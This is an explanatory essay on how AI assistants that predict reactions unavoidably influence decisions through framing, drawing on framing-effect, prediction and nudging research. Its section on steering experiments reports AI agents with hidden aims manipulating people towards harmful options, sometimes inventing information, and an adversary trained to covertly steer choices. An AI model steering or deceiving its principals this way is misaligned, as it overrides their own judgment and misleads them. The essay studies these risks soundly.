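# Unavoidable influence when an AI assistant can predict how a person will react to every presentation of their options

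## What does it mean to say that no presentation of options is neutral?

Unavoidable influence is a problem in the design of AI assistants. An assistant that leaves a decision to someone still has to describe the options, and its description can change what the person decides. If the assistant is also good at predicting people, it may know beforehand which description leads to which decision. It is then hard to say in what sense it has left the decision to the person.

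The *principal* is the person whose wishes the assistant is meant to serve. *Deference* means acting on the principal's stated view instead of the assistant's own judgment of what is best. For example, an assistant defers if it thinks a loan is unwise but arranges it because the principal asked. A *framing* is one way of presenting a set of options. It includes the wording, order and emphasis, which true facts the assistant mentions, and which option takes effect if the principal does nothing.

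*Choice architecture* is a wider term for arranging the setting in which someone chooses. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, introduce it with an imaginary director of school cafeterias. She finds through experiments that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at either end of the line. She has to put the food somewhere, so she has to decide what to do with that knowledge. Doctors who describe treatments and officials who lay out ballots are in the same position, though most of them don't realise it.

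The option that takes effect if the person does nothing is the *default*. There is nearly always a default, because some rule has to settle what happens to people who do not act. The main exception is required choice. Illinois, for instance, makes drivers say whether they want to be organ donors before it renews their licences. Even then, doing nothing has a result, since *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012) describes required choice as withholding the product until the person chooses. Defaults also have a strong effect on choices. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants, and according to Columbia Business School's summary, people choosing between two options pick a preselected one 27 percent more on average. However, several of the studies found no significant effect, and two found the reverse.

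### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programmes against a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the first programme.

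Both descriptions are true and each implies the other. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording sets. "Saved" sets it at 600 deaths. Each further life saved then adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 feels worth more than a third of saving 600, and the sure programme looks better than the gamble. "Die" sets the reference point at no deaths. Each further death then adds a little less to the badness, so 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) Tversky and Kahneman call the reference outcome "neutral", but they mean only that people count gains and losses from it, and a change of wording moves it.

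Each student saw only one version, so nobody can say which of them would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, we can infer from the figures that at least 50 people in 100 would take the sure programme under the first wording and gamble under the second.

Later work supports the effect but not always its size. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, respondents marked their preference on a scale from 1 (strongly for the sure programme) to 6 (strongly for the gamble). The average was 2.85 under the gain wording and 3.84 under the loss wording. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) rewrote the problem as a choice about COVID restrictions and put it to 1,000 Americans in 2020. The gap was only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, although most other replications from that year found a clear effect.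 The effect may also depend on what else a person has read. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let 198 students open cards with further details before they chose. Choices differed by 19 points between gain and loss wording when students had opened one card or none, but showed no clear difference when they had opened more. The students decided how much to read, and the gain scenarios always came first, so the reading may not be the cause.

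### The response map and steering power

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write *c*(*A*, *f*) for the option a person picks from the set *A* under the frame *f*. Ordinary choice theory includes only *A*. The person's *response map* is the function from frames to decisions when the options are fixed. Often the frame doesn't fully determine the decision, and the map then gives a probability for each option. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study such probabilities for whole populations of shoppers and warn that market shares alone do not reveal which shoppers a display influenced. An assistant that talks to one principal needs that person's map.

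*Steering power* is how much the assistant can influence the decision through framing alone. For a choice between two options, let *r*(*f*) be the probability that the principal picks a particular one under framing *f*. Steering power is the largest value of *r*(*f*) minus the smallest, over all the framings the assistant could use.

A principal who is buying a home must choose between two mortgages. The fixed-rate loan keeps the same interest rate for the whole term. The variable-rate loan usually starts cheaper, but its rate follows the market, so the payments can rise. The assistant has three accurate presentations ready, all containing the same facts. The numbers in this example are invented.

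| Presentation | Arrangement | Chance that the principal picks the variable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-first | Opens with how far the variable loan's payments could rise | 30% |
| Side-by-side | Sets out both loans under the same headings | 50% |
| Price-first | Opens with the variable loan's lower starting rate | 70% |

Steering power here is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. The direction is plausible because Mori, Diaz and Ziobrowski suggest, based on experiments with business professionals, that people who take adjustable-rate loans look mainly at the price and tend to ignore the risk.

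In this example, the facts stay the same. Salant and Rubinstein likewise count something as a frame only if it has no bearing on a rational assessment of the options. This report uses framing in a broader sense that includes the selection of facts, so a principal who changes course after a different presentation may do so partly because they learned something. High steering power is therefore not in itself a sign of irrationality.

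The assistant still chooses the odds when it picks the side-by-side presentation, even though this looks modest because it makes them even. It has chosen a 50% chance that the principal takes the variable loan over the 30% and 70% chances that the other two presentations would give. There is also no special reason to treat even odds as the principal's own. A principal who would otherwise have read a risk-first leaflet from the bank is now 20 points more likely to take the variable loan. If the bank added a third kind of loan, "even" would mean one chance in three.

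Choosing a presentation at random is not neutral either, because someone has to decide which presentations to include and how likely each one is. If the assistant shows the price-first version with probability *q* and the risk-first version otherwise, the chance that the person picks a variable-rate loan is 30 + 40*q* percent, so the assistant can set that chance anywhere from 30% to 70%. An equal lottery over all three presentations gives 50%, but adding a second price-first version, also at 70%, raises this to 55%.

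### What follows from perfect prediction

"Perfect prediction" could mean that the assistant knows the odds in the table exactly and that the rest is chance. In that case it selects odds when it selects a framing. Or it could mean that nothing is left to chance: the 50% reflected facts the assistant lacked, such as the principal's mood or the morning's news about interest rates, and with those facts it would know the decision itself. Even so, it could not always get either result. Suppose the framings push in the same direction every day, so that whenever the principal would take the variable loan after the risk-first version, they would also take it after the other two. Then on 30 days in 100 they take the variable loan whatever the assistant shows, on another 30 they take the fixed one, and on the remaining 40 the framing settles it. (If a framing that attracts the principal in one mood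 repels them in another, the framing could settle it on more days than that, in the extreme case on all of them.)

The statement that no presentation is neutral runs together three claims:

- Effect: every presentation has some influence on the decision.
- Foresight: the assistant knows what that influence will be.
- Motive: the assistant picks the presentation because of that influence.

Perfect prediction does not imply the claim about effect. Cheung and Masatlioglu describe a chooser whose preference does not depend on the frame, and who therefore makes the same choice under every frame. An assistant could predict such a principal without error and still have zero steering power. Whether presentations matter depends on the principal and the options, and the evidence above suggests that they matter often and by varying amounts. Johnson and colleagues make the stronger claim that "there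 is no neutral architecture", which is safer as a working assumption than as a law. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz call "everything matters" a good rule of thumb, which seems about right.

The claim also makes sense only when one presentation is compared with another. Presenting the price first raises the chance that the principal chooses a variable loan by 40 percentage points compared with presenting the risk first, and by 20 compared with a side-by-side presentation. The effect of presenting the price first cannot be measured against no presentation, because a principal who has not heard of the options cannot choose between them.

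An assistant that can predict how a person will react also foresees the reaction, almost by definition, though it may not always make the prediction. Similarly, a doctor who could work out how a patient will react to a particular phrase does not always do so.

An assistant can predict how a presentation will affect a person's decision without choosing it for that effect. One test of its motive is to imagine the forecasts reversed. Suppose the assistant had expected 70% from the risk-first version and 30% from the price-first one. If it would still have shown the same presentation, perhaps because it always lists loans alphabetically, the predicted decision was not its reason. If it would have switched, the predicted decision was at least part of its reason.

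The claim that a perfect predictor chooses the decision by choosing the presentation needs only two premises, that the decision varies with the framing and that the assistant foresees how. The assistant need not want either outcome. Even if it lists the options alphabetically, it knows what will happen and lets it happen. Nudging means shifting behaviour through how choices are set up, without removing options or much changing the incentives. Its defenders also argue that influence nobody can avoid may as well be put to good use, but that argument needs a further, moral premise.

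### Senses of "neutral"

People who ask for a neutral presentation may mean different things by "neutral", and an assistant's ability to predict reactions does not affect all these kinds of neutrality in the same way.

In the most demanding sense, a presentation is neutral if it has *no effect on the decision*. Thaler and colleagues consider this sense when their cafeteria director thinks of giving the children whatever they would choose "on their own". Her experiments have shown that the children's choices depend on the order of the food, so there is no independent choice for her to copy. Prediction doesn't create or remove this difficulty, but it does let the assistant find out whether a particular person's decision depends on the presentation. Any presentation is neutral in this sense for a principal who takes the same loan under every framing, but none is for the principal in the table,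 whose choice depends on the framing.

Customary presentations feel neutral because nobody notices them. Tversky and Kahneman give an example from a debate over whether shops could pass on the cost of credit-card payments. The card industry asked for the price difference to be called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. Each label implies that one of the two prices is normal, and shoppers give up a discount more readily than they pay a surcharge. If the industry's label had become customary, it would have seemed neutral while still favouring cards. An assistant that can predict the result can still follow custom, but it can't claim not to know whom the custom favours. Where there are several customs, it also knows how the person would react to each.

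Much practical advice aims for balanced content, but even balanced content raises problems. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment on how people respond to recommendations from an AI system. For the neutral condition, the researchers showed the chances of success and failure together in a table. They still had to put one column first, so they randomly assigned people to one order or the other. Gaines also tried a wording that mentioned both lives saved and deaths. More people picked the sure option with this wording than with either of the other two, rather than a number in between.

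*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reprints a language model's comparison of fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages that seems scrupulously fair. The fixed-rate loan comes first, with three advantages and two disadvantages, while the variable-rate loan has two advantages and three disadvantages. Two of those three, uncertain payments and the risk of higher ones, are nearly the same point. One could even up the count, but many texts would pass any reasonable test of balance. An assistant that can predict the person's reactions well knows which choice each text leads to, so it still chooses among outcomes when it chooses among balanced texts.

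A *random* presentation favours no option on purpose. Thaler and colleagues grant that arranging school cafeteria food at random would be "in one sense neutral", but note that the draw would leave children at some schools eating worse than children at others. An assistant with perfect prediction knows the odds of each choice before it draws, because it knows the pool of possible presentations and how the person would react to each. After the draw, it knows what the person will choose. The procedure is random only if the assistant shows whatever it draws, rather than drawing again when it dislikes the predicted choice.

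Last, a presentation can be *effect-blind*, meaning that whoever picked it did so for its own features, such as accuracy or relevance, without using any prediction of the decision it would produce. The alphabetical list is effect-blind, and so is the side-by-side comparison if the assistant chose it because it is easy to check. Both still have effects. The side-by-side comparison gives the variable loan a 50% chance of being chosen, regardless of why the assistant showed it. For most of history, people were neutral in this way without trying, because a clerk who can't predict a customer's reaction can't use it to choose what to say. To be effect-blind, an assistant that can predict the reaction has to ignore its prediction when choosing a presentation.

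## How well can AI predict and steer a person's response to a presentation?

Perfect prediction is an idealisation, and how far present systems fall short of it depends on what they have to predict. An assistant that knows the average effect of a change in wording can predict how many people in a large group will switch their choice. To predict how a single principal will react, it must also know whether that principal is one of the people who switch. Researchers have made much more progress with averages than with individuals.

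### Average effects

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, then a leading language model, on 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In a typical experiment, randomly chosen groups read different texts and answer the same questions, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would after reading each text, and took the difference between the simulated groups as its forecast. Across 476 effects, the correlation between forecast and result was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match, and human forecasters did no better.

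Correlation doesn't measure scale, however, so it would still be 1 if every forecast were exactly double the real effect. The same team later published a version of the study in *Nature*. According to the economist Bickley, GPT-4's forecasts were about twice as large as the real effects, but they ranked the texts well. An accurate ranking is enough for an assistant to choose the framing most likely to produce a certain decision. Bickley also describes a test of whether GPT-4 could be misused. It may refuse to write messages against vaccination, but it could help someone pick out the existing messages most likely to put people off a COVID vaccine.

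Language models are worse at predicting interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An assistant would have to predict an interaction to know whether a wording that sways most people will also sway a cautious home buyer.

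Training a language model on data from experiments can improve its predictions of how people will respond. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions were 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model they started from.

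### One person's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) predicted single decisions in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They used a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on nine tenths of the participants to make a model called Centaur. They then tested whether Centaur could predict each choice by the remaining participants from the ones the same person had already made in that session.

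Binz and colleagues scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood. The score for each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, and the final score is the average over all choices. A perfect predictor would score zero. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models for particular experiments 0.56. Centaur was a clear improvement but still far from certain. Its score means it typically gave about 64 percent probability to the option the person picked, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models.

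Centaur predicts from the current session alone, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not account for individual differences such as age and personality. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) therefore followed the same people across tasks. Each of the 601 participants was assigned six of twelve tasks, which included gambles and games about sharing money. The model predicted a person's choices in one task after reading that person's record from another. For comparison, it was sometimes given a stranger's record or no record. In every case, it could also see the person's earlier choices in the task it was predicting. For tasks about risk and delay, the model's score, where lower is better, was 0.889 with no record, 0.858 with a stranger's and 0.790 with the person's own. The person's own record raised the typical probability the model gave to their actual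 choice from roughly 41 to 45 percent. For tasks about categories and estimates, that probability rose only from 45 to 46 percent.

Results are weaker for questions less like laboratory games. A *digital twin* is a language model given a long record of a particular person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins from people's answers to over 500 questions and compared each twin with its person in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the answer scale.

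| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Most of the accuracy above chance came from general patterns in how people answer. The long record helped distinguish people from one another, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between them. In September 2026, Gupta still reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins do not replicate the views of the individuals they model. These studies mostly used models that newer ones have surpassed, so their figures are better read as showing what was possible at the time than as an upper limit.

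To steer a person, the assistant also has to predict how their choice would change from one presentation to another, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. Peng and colleagues note that the twins in *Twin-2K-500* reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the people themselves. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that agreement between human and model choices does not show that the same mechanism produced them. A model could therefore match people's choices on familiar presentations and mispredict their response to a new one.

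### Experiments on steering

In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a machine to steer people's choices. They first fitted a neural network to records of how people choose in a simple task. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this network to learn which rewards or images, in which order, pushed choices towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary controlled when each would give a reward. It had to make the same number of rewards available on both, so it could not simply assign more to the target. People still chose the target about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an even split. According to CSIRO, the Australian research agency where two of the three researchers worked, the other two experiments involved holding back a response and interacting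 with another player.

The adversary controlled what people received, not just how it described their options, so this goes beyond framing. But it shows that a model of human choice can be accurate enough to use in planning how to steer people. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, has since studied such adversaries using networks with only four hidden units, which are small enough to inspect. It also proposes a method for detecting reward schedules that covertly steer people.

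Later experiments used conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

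In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the manipulative agent that had no list of tactics and 59.6 percent with the one that did. For the helpful agent, the paper's results section gives 28.3 percent, but its abstract gives 35.8 percent. The lower figure fits the reported effect size (Cohen's *h* = 0.68, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions), so the gap is probably about 33 percentage points. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3 and 41.5 percent with the manipulative agents and 12.8 percent with the helpful agent. The list of tactics made almost no difference in either set of scenarios. Most participants called the manipulative agents helpful. The 33-point gap doesn't estimate the effect of accurate framing, because the agent with the tactics sometimes invented information and nobody had real money at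 stake.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) examines whether models have become more persuasive as their other abilities have grown. It reports two experiments with 19,145 people, which measured opinions straight after a short conversation. In the first, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study. That earlier study, which used an older model, had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. In the second experiment, the effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4.

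Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are making AI models substantially more persuasive. The comparison with advertisements partly supports this, but the two experiments do not show a rise from one generation of models to the next. In the first, everyone heard the same side of an issue, while in the second the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Grok 4 was tested in both and had a smaller effect in the second. It was also the least persuasive model overall, despite doing well on difficult academic questions.

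It is also hard to predict which approach will work. Earlier research found that telling a model to rely on information made it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues tried that instruction, GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's seemed to rise from 17.4 to 20.3.

### Limits in principle

Even with better models, the number of possible presentations will remain an obstacle to prediction. An assistant can put ten facts in 3,628,800 different orders, and if each fact has two possible wordings, there are more than 3.7 billion presentations. No one can try them all on a person, so the assistant has to generalise from a few. If it scores thousands of presentations and uses the one with the highest score, it will also tend to pick one whose score overstates its effect by chance. But even without finding the best presentation, the assistant can choose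 how to influence the person if it knows how their responses to two presentations would differ.

People are also inconsistent, which limits how well an assistant can predict their decisions. Peng and colleagues report that the twins in *Twin-2K-500* reached 72 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. This implies that the people themselves were only about 82 percent accurate. If a principal would pick the variable-rate loan 70 percent of the time after a certain presentation, a forecaster who sees only those odds can't be right more than 70 percent of the time. This inconsistency does not reduce steering power, which is the difference between the odds under different presentations.

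Hearing a prediction can also change how a person responds. In 1954, Herbert Simon studied this problem for published election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied it for social and economic forecasts. All three found that a public forecast can still come true if people's reactions change smoothly with the announced forecast.

In the two-option case, let *g*(*p*) be the chance that the principal takes the variable-rate loan after the assistant announces a chance of *p*. The forecast is accurate if *g*(*p*) = *p*. Since *g* is a probability, *g*(0) is at least 0 and *g*(1) is at most 1. So *g*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. If *g* has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1.

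For a slightly contrary principal, *g*(*p*) might be 0.7 − 0.4*p*. If the assistant announces 70 percent, the real chance drops to 42 percent. If it announces 50 percent, the forecast is correct. No forecast is correct for someone who always does the opposite of what they hear, because their reaction jumps instead of changing gradually with the forecast.

For a suggestible principal, several forecasts may each come true if announced. Suppose the chance that the principal picks an option is 20 percent after any announced forecast up to 30 percent, 80 percent after any forecast of 70 percent or more, and rises evenly in between. Then forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 percent would all come true. The assistant could disclose its prediction accurately and still choose which of the three to make true, because disclosure is part of the presentation and can steer people like any other part. An assistant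 that doesn't disclose its forecast avoids this problem.

### What survives imperfect prediction

Present AI assistants can knowingly make a person's decision more or less likely through their choice of wording, at least where the average effect of a wording is large and well established. From that average alone, an assistant can tell which wording is more likely to make a person switch, but not whether a particular person will. Present systems therefore don't support the claim that an assistant chooses a person's decision whenever it chooses a presentation.

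The forecasts need not be very good either. Suppose two framings differ by *d* percentage points in how often they lead to a decision, and the assistant correctly identifies the stronger one with probability *q*. Always using the framing it believes is stronger, rather than choosing between them by coin toss, raises the chance of that decision by (2*q* − 1)*d*/2 points. If the difference is 4 points and the forecasts are right three times in four, the gain is 1 point. A single principal would never notice, and it would be odd to say that the assistant had made the decision for them. But over a million such decisions, the assistant would change about 10,000. An assistant that always identified the stronger framing would change about 20,000.

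If *q* is one half, the assistant's forecasts are no better than guesses and the gain is zero. Forecasts even slightly better than guesses give it some ability to choose the odds.

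## If influence cannot be avoided, is deliberate steering acceptable?

An assistant that can change how likely a person is to choose an option must decide whether to do so on purpose. Employers and governments face the same question. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argue that it is acceptable to steer people towards what is good for them if they remain free to choose something else. Most later writers either defend or attack this view.

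### The cafeteria argument

Their example is an earlier version of the cafeteria director, who here works for a company. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend chance or malice. In 2003 they wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible. In their book *Nudge* (2008) the aim became to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves", and most of the later debate concerns this version. It has four premises:

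1. Someone has to arrange the options in one way or another.
2. Different arrangements lead people to different choices.
3. The arranger can tell which arrangement would leave people better off, as they themselves judge.
4. If people will be influenced anyway, it is acceptable to choose an arrangement for its good influence, so long as every option stays easy to take.

Therefore, the arranger may choose the arrangement that leaves people better off, as they themselves judge.

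It is hard to deny that someone has to arrange the options. Thaler and Sunstein point out that even requiring people to choose is an arrangement. When an employer makes everyone say whether they want to join a pension plan, more people join than when they have to opt in, and fewer than when they have to opt out. Many employees would also rather not decide.

However, Thaler and Sunstein draw too much from this. They define a policy as paternalistic by its goal, which is to influence people for their own good, but later write that "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices, is often unavoidable". Someone can affect choices without having that goal. A director who arranges food to maximise profit changes what people eat without caring whether it is good for them. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, therefore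 conclude that only influence is inevitable, not paternalism or nudging. The critics never disputed that influence is inevitable. Thaler (2008), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, a talk with the same title as the paper, still said "It's impossible not to meddle." An essay in Cato Unbound objects that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a framing, which works because people tend to accept a description as they find it.

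### How much do arrangements change choices?

The best-known example of a large effect comes from American pension plans. Thaler and Sunstein report a study by Madrian and Shea in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent when a company began enrolling new employees automatically. Part of that gap is due to timing, since most employees eventually join if the employer adds to their contributions.

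Averages over many kinds of nudge are smaller and more disputed. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move the average person to about the 67th percentile of people without the nudge.

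Journals publish successes more readily than failures, so the average effect in published studies is likely to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many results are missing. They ran it on all the effects and then on only the most precise effect from each study.

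| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction, all effects | After correction, most precise effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as rewording | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the paper by Maier and colleagues is easy to misread. Across all nudges, an average effect of zero fits the corrected data about as well as a nonzero one, so the question is open. The evidence against an average effect is strong only for information nudges, where zero fits about 34 times better than a nonzero effect. The paper also found that effects vary a great deal, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero.

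DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing failures by obtaining every trial run by two large American nudge units, teams that test such changes for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of academic papers. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached the conclusion in their title after a similar correction.

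Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of research, argued in September 2026 that an average near zero misleads when effects vary so much. Using its own method, it estimated that nudges with positive results have an average effect of 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60. The largest effect in the data, 3.08, comes from a study that served bigger portions in a cafeteria on some days. That figure is inflated because so many customers finished their main course, which left little variation to divide by. The effect was about 0.80 when measured by the calories in the whole meal.

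The blog is right that real effects in opposite directions can cancel out. But the 0.37 figure leaves out the failures, so a planner can't use it to predict the effect of a new nudge. If true effects were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the spread in the model Maier and colleagues used, the positive ones would still average about 0.24.

The spread in effects matters more when the arranger can predict which nudges will work. On that model, an arranger who can't predict this gets an average effect of 0.04, while one who can, and uses only those nudges, gets about 0.26. Small average effects are therefore little reassurance if the arranger predicts well.

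### Does the arranger know what is good for people?

People sometimes choose badly by their own standards. Thaler and Sunstein describe an experiment in which employees brought in their pension statements and looked at the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two copied the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

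Critics such as Rebonato, and Rizzo and Whitman, object that planners have their own biases and interests and know little about each person's aims. An assistant supplied by a lender might favour whichever mortgage earns the lender more. Sunstein replies, in a post reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that official error is a strong reason to keep people free to choose.

That reply works only if people use their freedom to correct the planner's mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein themselves suggest that defaults may stick mainly because of inertia, and inertia keeps people in a bad default as surely as in a good one. The better a default works, the less protection the right to opt out gives. One of their own tests has the same weakness. They suggest picking the arrangement that the fewest people leave, but people may stay because they are content or because they never got round to leaving.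 (The pension case is stronger than this suggests, because many employees also join when joining takes effort.)

### The circularity objection

If people's judgment of what makes them better off depends on how their options are framed, even a well-informed and well-meaning person can't use that judgment to choose the framing. Thaler and Sunstein noticed a version of this problem in 2003 and called it circularity. They hoped that in some cases most people would make the same choice from any starting point.

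Suppose the framing determines which mortgage the principal chooses. After the risk-first version, they take the fixed-rate loan and think the variable one would have been a mistake. After the price-first version, they take the variable loan and think the fixed one would have been a mistake. A framing passes the test by a given judgment if the principal chooses the loan that is best according to that judgment. If people choose what they judge best, every framing passes by the judgment it produces. But when two framings lead to different choices, each fails by the judgment the other produces. The test gives an answer only after someone has decided which judgment counts, so it cannot settle that question.

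The economist Robert Sugden developed the objection in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), which argues that "as judged by themselves" has two meanings in *Nudge*. It can refer to what people would judge if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, which economists call their latent preferences. It can also refer to what people already believe when they give in to temptation. For example, Thaler's dinner guests once thanked him for taking away a bowl of cashews that was spoiling their appetites.

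The guests clearly wanted the help, but Sugden thinks such cases are too few to support most nudges. Latent preferences cover far more cases, but they rely on the judgment of an imaginary version of the person. A man who has eaten fatty food for years may sincerely think he eats sensibly. A planner who nudges him towards salad is acting on the planner's own idea of what the man would think if he made no mistakes. Even a person free of error might choose different food depending on the display.

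Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, 2016) trace the idea of latent preferences to a model of a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. They object that the inner agent's rationality is simply assumed. Hausman (*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, 2022) adds that the latent-preference standard conflicts with behavioural economics' own finding that people have no stable ranking of their options.

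In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) replied that most cases are easier than this. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wants to stop smoking, and the pictures on the packet finally get him to do it. The hard case is Mary, who prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether cheap or expensive. For her, Sunstein concedes, "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", which means asking directly which plan would make her life go better. He still thinks people's own judgment rules out some nudges, such as a cafeteria steering Gretchen to salad if she turns out to dislike it.

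In his answer, Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, says that Sunstein wrongly treats people's judgment as settled once the nudge has worked. He borrows Sunstein's example of Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Shortly before surgery, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Whether he counts as better off by his own judgment then depends on when someone asks him. (The doctor also advises Thomas to have the operation, so he may partly be trusting an expert. Mary's case is cleaner.)

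Sunstein and Sugden also disagreed about how common self-control problems are. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 percent said they had one. Sugden objected that the question covered any issue, "large or small", and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He preferred to look at what people do. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, about 3,000 a week used a button to lock themselves out of their accounts. That is roughly one user in 900 each week, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many users wanted to gamble less.

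Sugden is right about the logic, and Sunstein is right that the problem doesn't arise for many nudges. The cases differ in whether the nudge changes a person's judgment or only helps them act on it. An assistant that reminds the principal to send off the mortgage papers is in the same position as Luke's doctor. When it chooses between the risk-first and price-first versions, it may be in the position of Mary's employer. The principal's satisfaction afterwards proves little, because the better an assistant is at producing satisfaction, the more easily it passes a test based on it.

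Asking directly about welfare doesn't avoid the dispute either. In *Behavioral welfare economics*, Sunstein argues that accounts of welfare based on happiness, on preferences and on objective goods each leave something out. Thoma (2020) describes Sugden's alternative as ranking sets of options instead of outcomes. That ranking can't help the assistant choose a presentation, because all three presentations offer the same two loans.

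### Is it acceptable to aim at an influence?

Even if the arranger knows what would leave people better off, the cafeteria argument still needs the moral premise that unavoidable influence may as well be good influence. Hausman and Welch rejected this premise in a 2010 essay that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it. But they think shaping choices on purpose still differs from doing it by accident, even if the influence is equally strong. In their words, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

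They also don't think that keeping every option open is enough to make steering acceptable. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing hidden messages on television, and compare it with one that punishes drivers who don't wear seat belts. The viewers lose some control over their own thinking even though they keep every option, while the drivers have fewer options but still make up their own minds.

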